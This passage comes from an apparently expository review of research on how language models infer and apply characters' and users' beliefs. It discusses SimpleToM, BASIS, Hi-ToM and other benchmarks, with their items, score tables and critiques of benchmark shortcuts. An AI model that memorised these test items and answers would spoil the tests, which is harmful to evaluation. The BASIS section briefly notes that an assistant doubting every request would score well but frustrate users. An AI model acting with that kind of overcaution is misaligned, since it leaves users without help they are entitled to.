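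Changing an earlier entry is more informative than changing the last one, which would only test whether the model copies it. For example, the experimenter could insert "Esther can't read the label" after the fourth sentence and delete everything the model wrote later. If the model then writes "unknown" and answers accordingly, the change has affected both its later reasoning and its answer.

A model may fail to follow an edited step because the step contradicts the story. If the story makes clear that Esther can read, for example, a good reasoner should reject a step that says she can't. The model would then look unfaithful even though its reasoning was sound. Experimenters can partly avoid this problem by editing details that the story leaves open, or by comparing false steps with equally long edits that don't change the meaning.

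Few studies have run tests like this on written beliefs. Shinoda and colleagues, who used a model judge to rate the faithfulness of prefilled replies, wrote that the connection between interventions and faithfulness is relatively unexplored in theory-of-mind research. In the closest experiments, Jeon and Lee improved answers by inserting correct statements about what a character didn't know, and Yin and colleagues did so by supplying correct beliefs. These results don't show that a model relies on its own steps, or that a false step would mislead it.

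Two recent studies did edit beliefs, but in systems that store them as numbers rather than sentences:

- *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* reports that reversing beliefs held with high confidence often changed the predicted action, while changing uncertain beliefs had very little effect. The comparison is a little unfair because the edits differ in size. Moving a belief from 0.9 to 0 is a much larger change than moving one from 0.45 to 1.
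- *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a system that predicts which of 24 places an agent is heading for. Changing its record so that the agent believes the destination is closed reliably made that prediction less likely. Marking the alternatives as open did little, mostly because the agent already believed they were open.

Both systems calculate their predictions from the stored beliefs, so some dependence is built in. A language model can answer directly from the story, bypassing the written beliefs, so the same edits would be worth trying on a language model.

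### Beliefs listed separately from the answer

*OmniToM* scores the beliefs that models list for 895 ToMBench stories, which cover false beliefs, persuasion, hints and social blunders. GPT-5 compares each model's list with a reference list. In a second task, the models label 22,343 beliefs.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at listing beliefs, but its F1 score was only 61.6 out of 100. Most models were much better at extracting facts than at saying what a particular person believed about them. Gemini scored 78.5 for facts and 52.9 for first-order beliefs, while Mistral Small scored 86.1 and 42.3. In the labelling task, models correctly labelled who had access to the information only 56% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for always choosing the most common label.

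The absolute scores depend a lot on the judge. Replacing GPT-5 with Llama 3.3 70B raised them by 14 to 19 points, although the order of the models barely changed. GPT-5 agreed with human judgements 88% of the time, compared with 76% for Llama, so its lower scores are probably more accurate.

Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, who built the test, emphasise that models rank differently on listing beliefs than on answering questions, but much of the difference comes from one model, Gemma 3 27B. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.40 across all nine models and 0.81 without Gemma. Models that list beliefs well therefore usually answer well too, perhaps just because they are better models overall.

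Models sometimes answered correctly but listed the characters' beliefs incorrectly. In the paper's example, Bob leaves and Alice moves a ball from a box to a basket. The model correctly predicts that Bob will look in the box, but is wrong about what Bob thinks Alice believes. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of a complete and accurate set of beliefs. These errors don't prove that answers are independent of the written steps, because the models listed the beliefs and answered the questions in response to separate prompts.

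### Tracking beliefs without writing them down

If a model can work out characters' beliefs before it writes anything, its written steps may only report or repeat part of that work. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied the internal computations of Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B as they answered questions directly. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. If neither can see what the other is doing, the correct answer to "What does Bob believe is in Carla's container?" is "unknown".

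They found that the models keep track of who did what by position, roughly as follows:

1. The model marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. It stores the marks for a person and a container with the drink that belongs to them.
3. When a question names a person and a container, it uses their marks to find the position of the right drink.
4. It uses that position to go back and fetch the word for the drink.

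Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 "lookbacks". When the story says that one person can see the other, a third lookback lets the model add what the observed person knows to the observer's beliefs. The researchers are less sure what information this third lookback retrieves.

The evidence comes from editing a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. Researchers ran the model on two stories and copied activations from the second run into the first. In one example, the correct answer was "coffee" for the first story and "tea" for the second. Copying activations from a late layer changed the first answer to "tea", as one would expect if the model had already retrieved the word by that layer.

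Copying activations from somewhat earlier layers changed the answer to "beer", which was wrong for both questions. That makes sense if the copied activations represented "the first drink" rather than "tea", because beer came first in the original story. The result is hard to explain as simple word association, and it is causal evidence, which Nickel and colleagues' correlations can't provide.

The study is limited because each experiment used 80 stories that the model had already answered correctly, and the stories have only two people and simple events. The prompts also explained when to answer "unknown" and, when relevant, stated who could see whom. Prakash and colleagues found signs of the same mechanism on BigToM, which has more natural stories, but they didn't study models that were writing out their reasoning.

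This is encouraging for the release reading, on which a prompt brings out an ability the model already has, because some models plainly can track simple beliefs without written steps. But the experiments don't show that the same mechanism is present and inactive when a model answers wrongly, as the release reading requires. *Mechanist* (2026) offers some support on that point. It identifies separate groups of attention heads, the components that move information between words, that handle knowledge and beliefs. These groups develop gradually during pretraining, so prompting doesn't create them. Adjusting their strength improved answers more reliably than a hint in the prompt did, with no extra training.

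It remains plausible that, in harder stories, written steps supply inferences the model would otherwise miss. Prakash and colleagues told the models who could see whom, which models often get wrong when they have to infer it. If a model first wrote "Sam can see the popcorn", its lookbacks could then use that statement to work out what Sam believes.

The models needed no extra text for these stories, since they computed the answer before generating any. Nested beliefs might be different. Each lookback uses some of a model's layers, and in Llama 3 70B the answer lookback finishes only around layer 56, so several in sequence might not fit into one pass. Writing down an intermediate belief would let the model start the next step from its first layer. This explanation is speculative but testable. If it is right, correct intermediate beliefs should help more as the nesting gets deeper, and irrelevant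 text of the same length should help much less.

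## From knowing a belief to predicting behaviour

A model can correctly work out what someone believes and then ignore it when predicting what they will do. *SimpleToM* tests for this with two-sentence stories. In one, a can of crisps has mould in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the till. Each story has three questions:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
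- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
- Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The question about Mary's awareness requires an explicit inference. The questions about predicting and judging her behaviour require applied inferences, because neither mentions what she knows. The stories also leave out words like "see" and "notice", so a model has to infer that Mary can't see inside a closed can.

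To build the test, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues had language models write 3,600 stories about ten everyday situations, such as buying second-hand goods or carrying something in a closed bag. They kept the 1,147 stories that all three annotators approved and tested 21 models on them. Random guessing would score 50% on each question.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
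| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.5 | 97.0% | 67.8% | 26.7% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-5 almost always recognised that the character was unaware, but it wrongly predicted what they would do in more than a third of the stories. Most models scored far below chance on the judgement questions, so they consistently called reasonable behaviour unreasonable. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings of the judgement question on three models, and none scored above 30%. People who answered 150 of the test's questions were much more consistent across the three types of question.

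The test has no stories in which the character knows the hidden fact, so the right answers are always that the character is unaware, will carry on as normal, and is reasonable to do so. Gu and colleagues left out true-belief stories because a model could answer those questions from the facts alone, but pairing them with false-belief stories would solve that problem. Without such pairs, a model that prefers to answer "no" would seem excellent at recognising what characters know, and the gap between explicit and applied inference would look larger than it is.

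### Reminders and tailored instructions

Gu and colleagues tried to close the gap by reminding models of their own answers about what the character knew. The reminder added the awareness question and the model's answer to the prompt, so if the model had wrongly said that Mary knew about the mould, the reminder would repeat the mistake. They also tried a general instruction to think step by step, and a tailored one that added "Think carefully about what each person is aware or not aware of."

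| Prompt | GPT-4o, behaviour | Llama 405B, behaviour | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaviour | GPT-4o, judgement | Llama 405B, judgement | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 49.5% | 58.2% | 67.0% | 15.3% | 10.0% | 24.9% |
| General step by step | 62.8% | 57.2% | 77.2% | 39.2% | 35.2% | 39.4% |
| Reminder | 82.8% | 89.5% | 96.9% | 42.2% | 25.8% | 84.1% |
| Tailored step by step | 87.4% | 87.5% | 92.7% | 86.7% | 79.9% | 77.8% |
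| Tailored, with reminder | 93.5% | 94.9% | 96.9% | 94.7% | 90.7% | 96.5% |

The reminder helped these three models a lot with predicting behaviour, but only Claude then did well on judgement. All three models' own answers about awareness were right at least 95% of the time, so their reminders were nearly as accurate as gold ones. GPT-3.5's answers were usually wrong, and its behaviour score rose only from 7.6% to 12.2%.

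One printed response illustrates why general reasoning is less useful. Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards a community garden. When told to think step by step, GPT-4o wrote that the neighbour's main concern would be safety and predicted a call to animal control. Its lengthy reasoning about the snake did not address whether the neighbour knew about it. With the tailored instruction, GPT-4o wrote that the neighbour did not know about the snake.

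The hint about awareness had much less effect when the prompt didn't also ask for step-by-step reasoning. Gu and colleagues put almost the same hint in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. GPT-4o then scored 20.5% on judgement, compared with 39.2% for general reasoning without the hint and 86.7% for reasoning with it. Llama scored 15.4%, 35.2% and 79.9% respectively. The hint's position also changed, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of asking for reasoning, but I think it is good evidence that these models needed both to write some reasoning and to be told what to reason about.

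These gains have the same weakness as the original scores. A prompt that makes a model more likely to treat people as unaware would raise every score in the table, and Jeon and Lee found that merely mentioning a character's thoughts can have that effect. Adding stories in which a shop assistant tells Mary about the mould would show whether the tailored instruction improves reasoning or just changes the default answer.

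### Missing capacity or unused competence

The reminder contains only what the model has already inferred, so its success suggests that the model had the knowledge but wasn't using it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, by Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (October 2026), compares this explanation, the unused-competence hypothesis, with the missing-capacity hypothesis. Under the first, models have the relevant social knowledge but don't apply it consistently. Under the second, they lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a mental state to a prediction.

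Saxena and colleagues tested three fairly small models on SimpleToM's stories. In one condition, the prompt included the same kind of reminder, again with the model's own answer. In another, it included one solved question about how someone in a similar situation would behave.

| Model | Question | Direct answer | Reminder | Solved example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Awareness | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
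| Llama 3.1 8B | Behaviour | 28.9% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Judgement | 26.2% | 34.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Awareness | 83.4% | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Behaviour | 50.7% | 62.0% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Judgement | 74.0% | 85.4% | 45.4% |
| GPT-oss 20B | Awareness | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-oss 20B | Behaviour | 69.6% | 74.8% | 73.4% |
| GPT-oss 20B | Judgement | 3.1% | 17.6% | 26.8% |

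Llama's behaviour score more than doubled with a reminder, which fits the unused-competence hypothesis well. The solved example improved behaviour prediction by about as much, but it nearly halved Llama's judgement score and cut Qwen's by 29 points. If the example had prompted these models to use what they knew about people's beliefs, both kinds of applied inference should have improved. A simpler explanation is that the example showed someone carrying on as normal, and the models learned to pick that kind of option. GPT-oss fits this explanation less well because its judgement score rose, although it stayed well below chance.

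Saxena and colleagues also tried test-time training, which makes small, temporary changes to a model's weights before each question. Training on the solved example raised Llama's behaviour score to 37.1% alone and to 69.7% with the reminder. On Hi-ToM's nested beliefs, training on solved questions raised Llama's accuracy from 41.4% to 54.4%, while training on the text of the stories alone left it unchanged. The answers therefore helped, and Saxena and colleagues accept that such gains don't prove the knowledge was already in the model.

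The best evidence for missing capacity comes from DynToM's questions about how mental states change between scenes. Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table of each character's correct beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions in every scene. Overall accuracy rose only from 35.7% to 42.2% for Qwen, from 19.7% to 22.0% for Llama and from 13.0% to 14.5% for GPT-oss, which was still close to chance. The models often failed to identify how the states had changed even when the states were in the prompt. Similarly, Jung and colleagues found that giving models a correct list of what people perceived did little to improve their answers to false-belief questions.

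Neither hypothesis explains all the results. Unused competence better explains Llama's behaviour predictions, while the failures on DynToM suggest that something more is missing. But the models had no chance to write any reasoning about the table, because the experiment scored each option by the probability the model assigned to its text. Even the condition labelled "chain-of-thought" seems to have added the instruction and scored the options immediately. We therefore can't tell from these results whether written reasoning would have closed the gap.

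The scoring method also affects how big the gap looks. Gu and colleagues, who had models write their answers, report 25.3% on behaviour and 23.4% on judgement for Qwen2.5 7B. Saxena and colleagues report 50.7% and 74.0% for the same model on the same stories. The 50-point difference on judgement is larger than the effect of any prompt Saxena and colleagues tried on SimpleToM, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact size of the gap in small models.

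### Choosing whom to help

A model that correctly predicts someone's behaviour may still not respond usefully. In a 2025 position paper, Riemer and colleagues argue that predicting others is different from adapting to them, and that theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are broken. For example, a model could predict that Ana will look for her keys in the drawer but fail to tell her that they are in the basket.

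Zhou, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?*, had already tested something close to this. Their task, Thinking for Doing, reuses about 500 of ToMi's stories. In one, Owen leaves the room and Nathan moves a suit from a cupboard to a basket. They added a sentence saying that both men plan to use the suit soon. They then replaced the question about Owen's belief with one about who would benefit most from helpful information, and the correct answer is Owen.

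| Model | Original ToMi question | Whom to help |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Bison | 87% | 16% |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | 87% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 74% | 15% |
| GPT-4 | 93% | 50% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 26% |

People found the new question easy. Zhou and colleagues gave about 80 of the stories to 20 untrained people, and at least 17 of the 20 agreed on each story.

To find out where the models went wrong, they tried three hints:

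- The helpful information is about an item's location.
- Owen will look for the suit in the cupboard.
- The cupboard and the basket are both in the lounge, and nobody leaves a room unless the story says so.

The hints about the item's location and about where Owen would look both greatly raised accuracy, but spelling out the layout of the room had little effect. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding the relevant inference when nobody has asked for it.

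That is probably part of the explanation, but the hints don't isolate it well. The hint that the information concerns an item's location clarifies a vague question without telling the model anything about anyone's mind. Its success suggests that some models hadn't understood what kind of help the question was about. The hint about Owen states a gold inference, but it also names only Owen, so a model could get the right answer by repeating his name. A similar sentence about Nathan, who knows where the suit is, would have been a useful control.

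### Foresee and Reflect

Zhou and colleagues then wrote a prompt, Foresee and Reflect, that gives no hints about the specific story. The model fills in a form listing what each character will probably do next and up to three problems they might run into. For each problem, it answers "Can I help with it now by providing information?" It then reasons over the completed form and chooses which character to help.

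GPT-4's accuracy rose from 50% to 71%, and the other models gained 12 to 18 points. Ordinary step-by-step prompting didn't help much. Both halves of the form contributed to the gain, since GPT-4 scored only 53% without the predictions and 60% without the questions about helping.

The prompt also worked on some other kinds of stories. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4 which character needed emotional support in 20 stories about faux pas, in which someone accidentally says something hurtful. GPT-4 scored 31% with the bare question, 39% with step-by-step reasoning and 76% with Foresee and Reflect. On stories in which three people handle the same object, it scored 95% with Foresee and Reflect and 36% with step-by-step reasoning. But on stories with two objects in two rooms, it scored higher with step-by-step reasoning (71%) than with Foresee and Reflect (56%).

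Like SimToM, the prompt falls between release and supply, because it tells the model to look for problems that information could solve, which is most of what the original question left out.

Zhou and colleagues also replaced the predictions with false ones, such as a character going to the bedroom to sleep when nothing in the story suggested it. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 71% to 42%, below its score with no form. This result is valuable because few experiments on theory of mind change the written steps directly. It shows that GPT-4's choice depended on the content of the steps, but people wrote the false predictions, and the model may have treated them as part of the story.

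### Acting on a user's mistaken belief

*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when a user's request rests on a mistaken belief. In its main example, a program stops with an error because it can't find a package. The user thinks the package is missing and asks the assistant to reinstall it. The package is installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling won't help.

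They first looked at how often this happens in practice, using 100 long conversations between programmers and coding assistants. Annotators judged the user's opening instruction incomplete or incorrect in 47 of them, and linked 42 of these cases to the user's limited view of the project or to their preferences and assumptions. The assistant recognised and addressed the problem in only 9 of the 47. In 22 it followed the instruction as given, and in 16 it asked questions without noticing that the user was mistaken.

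The test has 390 cases, written by language models from existing datasets, about software, culture, education and personal preferences. In one condition, the model was only asked to help. In the other, it first had to state what the user believed and what sort of person they were, then use this in its solution. Another model marked the solutions against a checklist. The table gives the average share of checklist items met, calculated from the separate scores for the four subjects.

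| Model | Asked to help | Infers the user's belief first | The same, with ten turns of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.4% | 37.5% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6% | 37.9% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3% | 47.5% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6% | 31.2% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8% | 15.7% | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 5.5% | 11.2% | 28.5% |

All six models did better when they inferred the user's belief first. Generic step-by-step prompting helped far less in the two models whose averages allow a comparison. GPT-5.6-Sol rose only to 26.0% and Qwen3.8-27B to 20.7%, each less than two points above a plain request for help. So 2026 models still have a gap between inferring a belief and using it, and what they write about before answering still affects how well they do.

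The conversation history helped even more than the inference. Without it, a model often lacks the evidence to identify what the user has misunderstood, which partly explains the low scores in the first two columns. Ruan and colleagues didn't test the plain request for help with the history included. A model given ten turns of evidence might identify the mistake without being prompted to, so the written inference might add much less in a real conversation.

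They also supplied beliefs and profiles directly. Correct ones generally improved the solutions, while ones taken from other users made the solutions worse on average, as false predictions did in Zhou and colleagues' work. So the mere presence of text about the user's mind can't explain the improvement.

BASIS lacks the same control as SimpleToM, because the user is always mistaken. Asking a model to explain what the user believes strongly hints that the belief might be false, and an assistant that doubted every request would do well on this test. Such an assistant would be tiresome to work with, since 53 of the 100 real conversations began with a complete and correct instruction. The test needs cases in which the right response is to do what the user asked.

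Ruan and colleagues' results on teamwork are less open to this objection. They used two existing tests in which several AI agents each have only part of the information, and told the agents to consider one another's mental states. Qwen3.8-27B's score rose from 67.4 to 75.3 on one test and from 29.6 to 34.9 on the other, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash made similar gains. Comparing this instruction with one of the same length about something else, such as checking for errors, would show how much of the improvement came from considering other agents' mental states.

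### Building the prediction from beliefs

Another way to close the gap is to build a system that has to use beliefs to predict actions. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* takes this approach with survey data from people caught in wildfires. The system tracks six beliefs, such as "my home is in danger", and how they strengthen or weaken one another. A language model turns the text of each situation into numbers, and the system uses these to calculate the probability of every combination of beliefs:

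$$P(b) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\sum_{i}\phi_i(b_i) + \sum_{i<j}\phi_{ij}(b_i,b_j)\right)$$

Here *b* is one combination of held and unheld beliefs. The term *φᵢ* measures how well the situation and the person's earlier beliefs support belief *i*, *φᵢⱼ* measures how well two beliefs go together, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. With six beliefs there are 64 combinations. A further component predicts the person's action from the beliefs alone, so changing an inferred belief can change the predicted action.

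The system learns from what people did, without any labels for what they believed. With Llama 3 70B as its language model, it correctly predicted whether people evacuated 92.9% of the time, compared with 68.9% when the language model answered directly. The direct score is exactly what the model would get by always giving the more common answer, and its low score on a measure of balance is consistent with this. The comparison favours the new system, though, because it was trained on wildfire data and the language model was not.

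The results on SimpleToM's stories are more puzzling. The table compares the system with direct answers and with SimToM, which removes events the character doesn't know about.

| Language model | Belief, direct | Action, direct | Action, SimToM | Belief, belief graph | Action, belief graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.0% | 73.2% | 58.0% | 91.7% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.9% | 50.5% | 90.0% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
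| Llama 3 70B | 96.8% | 75.6% | 93.0% | 85.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94.7% | 76.7% | 95.0% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.3% | 51.8% | 78.0% | 96.1% | 99.1% |

With all five language models, the belief graph predicted actions more accurately than beliefs. If predicting an action correctly required inferring the belief correctly, mistakes about beliefs should have led to mistakes about actions. The likely reason is again that everyone in these stories is unaware, so a system trained on their actions can learn to always predict that people will carry on as normal, whatever it infers about their beliefs.

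SimToM's gains with four of the models are easier to understand. Its filter removes the sentence about the mould, and nothing else in the story suggests that Mary, who is buying crisps, would report a problem.

### Do inferences and predictions fit together?

All these tests compare a model's answers with answers that people consider correct. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues propose a different approach in *ToM4AI 2025*, a volume of workshop papers edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. They define theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. Someone with such a model can run it forwards, to predict actions from beliefs and desires, or backwards, to infer beliefs and desires from actions. The two sets of answers should agree, even if they differ from what people would say.

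Their test uses a simple world in which a character stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket fifty steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The character likes one or both fruits and has some belief about what is in each container, which may be wrong. The test works as follows:

1. For each of the 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents, ask GPT-4o whether the character will go to the box or the basket, and record the probability it gives to each.
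2. Use Bayes' rule to calculate what GPT-4o should infer about the character's mind from each action, given those predictions.
3. Ask GPT-4o directly what the character believes or wants, and compare its answers with the calculated ones.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a mental state *m* after seeing an action *a*:

$$P(m \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid m)\,P(m)}{\sum_{m'} P(a \mid m')\,P(m')}$$

In an example with invented numbers, a character likes only apples and is equally likely to think they are in the basket or in the box. GPT-4o gives a 90% chance that she will walk to the basket if she thinks the apples are there, and a 10% chance if she thinks they are in the box. If she does walk to the basket, GPT-4o should assign a 90% probability to her thinking the apples are there. If it assigns 50%, its prediction and its inference don't come from the same model of her mind.

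GPT-4o's inferences did not correlate positively with the calculated ones. Muchovej and colleagues repeated the test with a logically equivalent story about films, where the correlation was 0.03 for beliefs, 0.13 for beliefs and desires together, and 0.57 for desires alone. GPT-4o's answers to the two versions also didn't match.

A more lenient check tested only whether the mental state GPT-4o inferred would lead it to predict the action it had just seen. In the film world, this was true 81% to 89% of the time. With only two possible actions, many mental states fit either one, so the check is fairly easy to pass.

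Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks core features of theory of mind. I find the evidence good for beliefs but weaker for desires, where the correlation of 0.57 is well above zero. The probabilities a model gives to its next word may also be a poor guide to how confident it is, and nobody checked whether people would be coherent by the same standard. GPT-4o is also an old model. But the test has a big advantage over SimpleToM and BASIS because it covers both true and false beliefs, so a model can't pass by assuming that everyone is mistaken.

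The result also suggests why reminders help. If a model predicts behaviour without using its own inferences about people's minds, putting an inference into the prompt supplies a link that the model doesn't make itself. Researchers could check this by repeating the test with GPT-4o's stated inference written before each prediction. If this explanation is right, its predictions should agree much more closely with its inferences, and the improvement should be greatest for beliefs, where the two were least related.

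## Models trained to reason before they answer

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason before answering. The model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Most of the problems are in fields such as maths and programming, where a computer can check the result. Researchers disagree about whether reasoning first also helps with theory of mind, and GPT-5's poor predictions on SimpleToM are one reason to doubt it.

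### Reasoning models against ordinary ones

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with four ordinary ones. Each cell below gives the ordinary model's score first, then the reasoning model's.

| Pair | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o4-mini | 60.7%, 54.7% | 82.2%, 79.2% | 79.7%, 80.3% |
| GPT-4o, o3 | 60.7%, 74.7% | 82.2%, 81.7% | 79.7%, 81.8% |
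| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4%, 54.9% | 78.2%, 74.9% | 76.3%, 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | 55.8%, 48.1% | 70.5%, 64.8% | 67.4%, 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 58.6%, 68.0% | 73.2%, 71.4% | 75.4%, 77.5% |

The reasoning models did better in every pair on ToMBench and worse in every pair on ToMATO, and the results on Hi-ToM were mixed. The two Qwen3 comparisons best isolate the effect of reasoning because the same model answers with its reasoning switched on or off, whereas GPT-4o and o3 differ in many other ways.

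Even the gains on ToMBench were uneven. Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score on belief questions from 65.6% to 83.3% but lowered its score on knowledge questions from 55.5% to 47.9%. On Hi-ToM, DeepSeek-R1 answered 76.2% of first-order questions correctly, compared with 65.0% for DeepSeek-V3, but only 19.6% of fourth-order questions, compared with 60.8% for V3.

### More effort, lower scores

OpenAI lets users choose how much effort its reasoning models spend. On Hi-ToM, o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest setting to 69.3% at the highest. The setting made almost no difference on ToMATO or ToMBench.

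Gong and colleagues then limited how long the open models could reason. When a model reached the limit, their program forced it to answer by inserting the marker that ends reasoning. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% on Hi-ToM, far above its scores with unlimited reasoning or none. On ToMATO, the best limit raised Qwen3-32B's score only from 71.4% to 72.8%, slightly below its score with reasoning off.

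A step-by-step prompt also helped the ordinary models on Hi-ToM, raising DeepSeek-V3 from 66.5% to 72.3% and Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning off, from 52.5% to 64.7%. Both starting scores are lower than in the main comparison, where the same models scored 69.4% and 58.6%, and Gong and colleagues don't explain the difference. Measured against those higher scores, the gains are about 3 and 6 points.

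Gong and colleagues conclude that moderate reasoning helps with theory of mind, while prolonged reasoning leads models to abandon correct answers. They also found that wrong answers tended to follow longer reasoning, but this is weak evidence that the length caused the errors, since hard questions would produce both.

### Did the models run out of room?

A more mundane explanation is that the output limit cut some responses off before the model answered. Gong and colleagues capped output at 2,048 tokens for every model whose settings allowed it, which is roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters of English at a little over four characters per token. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, about where the cap would have taken effect. A model that reaches the cap before answering gets no credit, however good its reasoning was.

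The paper's appendix doesn't rule this out. It charts response lengths and lists five kinds of reasoning error, but it doesn't report how many responses ended without an answer. Truncation probably isn't the only cause, because the listed errors are real ones, such as updating a character's belief after he has left the room. But the appendix doesn't report how often each error occurred.

Truncation explains the results of the thinking-limit experiment at least as well as overthinking does. A limit of 1,500 tokens would make a model answer before the general cap cut off its response. On Hi-ToM, Qwen3-32B did best with a limit of 2,000 tokens, 48 below that cap. If the cap applied to Qwen3-32B, the limit barely reduced the room it had to think, so the benefit more likely came from being forced to answer. Truncation could also explain o3's decline if the cap covered its hidden reasoning, because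 higher effort would have used more of the available tokens.

Rerunning DeepSeek-R1 with a much larger cap would be an easy way to settle the matter. Until someone does, the Hi-ToM results are poor evidence that longer reasoning impairs theory-of-mind inference.

### Working backwards from the options

Gong and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often went through Hi-ToM's 15 answer options looking for one they could justify. Without the options, when models had to name the location themselves, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 48.1% to 62.9% with reasoning on, but fell from 55.7% to 51.0% with reasoning off.

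Gong and colleagues call this an option-matching shortcut. The printed example supports this explanation, since the model's reasoning is orderly without the options and chaotic with them. But checking 15 options also takes many tokens, so removing them may have helped partly by letting more responses finish. Comparing response lengths with and without the options would help separate the two explanations.

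They also tested two interventions on open models. One, Slow-to-Fast, counts how many times the model writes "wait", which often precedes another round of checking. When the model is about to write it a third time, Slow-to-Fast inserts an instruction to answer by intuition. On Hi-ToM, this raised the score from 57.1% to 70.1% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, but by only 0.2 points for Qwen3-32B.

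With Slow-to-Fast, Qwen3-8B scored 55.7% on Hi-ToM and 70.0% on ToMATO, almost the same as its scores with reasoning off. On these two tests, the intervention seems to have undone the harm from reasoning without adding any benefit.

Think-to-Match combines Slow-to-Fast with hiding the answer options until the model has finished thinking. It improved scores on Hi-ToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench, where a question can have many reasonable answers and the model can use the options to work out which kind is expected. In one ToMBench story, a child smiles at another child while the two watch others play. Without the options, the model guessed that the smile might be a signal to go to the park, which wasn't one of the choices. Looking at the options can therefore be a sensible way to interpret a vague question.

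### What a high score on Hi-ToM means

DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.0% on second-order questions, 63.3% on third-order questions and 60.8% on fourth-order questions. If each higher order required more nested reasoning, its accuracy should have fallen.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a simple rule that answers 99% of Hi-ToM's third- and fourth-order questions. For "Where does Ana think Ben thinks Carla thinks the keys are?", the rule is to say where the keys were when Ana left the room and ignore everyone else. They found shortcuts in four of the eight tests they checked: Hi-ToM, ToMi, FANToM and ExploreToM. ExploreToM's stories come from a program that searches for ones models find hard.

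You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, explain why such rules work. They count how many different events a question depends on, which they call its effective order:

$$r = |\{s_1, \ldots, s_k\}|$$

Here *k* is the number of people in the question, and *sⱼ* is the latest event that settles what the first *j* of them believe. In the story of Ana's keys, suppose Ben watches her put them in the drawer. "Where does Ben think Ana thinks the keys are?" has an effective order of two, because Ben's own belief comes from the later move but his view of Ana's belief comes from her putting the keys in the drawer. "Where does Ana think Ben thinks the keys are?" also names two people, but its effective order is one, because her putting the keys in the drawer settles both her own belief and her view of Ben's.

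By this measure, only 3 of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions need four separate events, and the average question needs 2.07. For 85% of the 120 questions, the right answer is also the object's real location or the answer to a shorter version of the question. Only 36.2% of ToMi's second-order questions have an effective order of two.

Hi-ToM also has a labelling problem. It includes each of its 600 questions twice, in different prompts, and You and colleagues found that 138 of these pairs have conflicting official answers. A model that gave the same answer to both copies of every question could score at most 88.5%. Gong and colleagues' percentages imply 240 questions for each order, so they appear to have used both copies. The conflicts don't explain why some models beat others, but they make small differences on this test even less meaningful.

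### Altered stories

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, by de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (January 2026), is more favourable to reasoning. They gave psychological tests to GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude, and ran Claude with thinking on and off. Nearly every model got full marks on stories like that of Sally and Anne. Thinking made no overall difference to Claude's score on stories about lies, jokes and sarcasm, but raised its score from 92% to 100% on a test with more deeply nested mental states.

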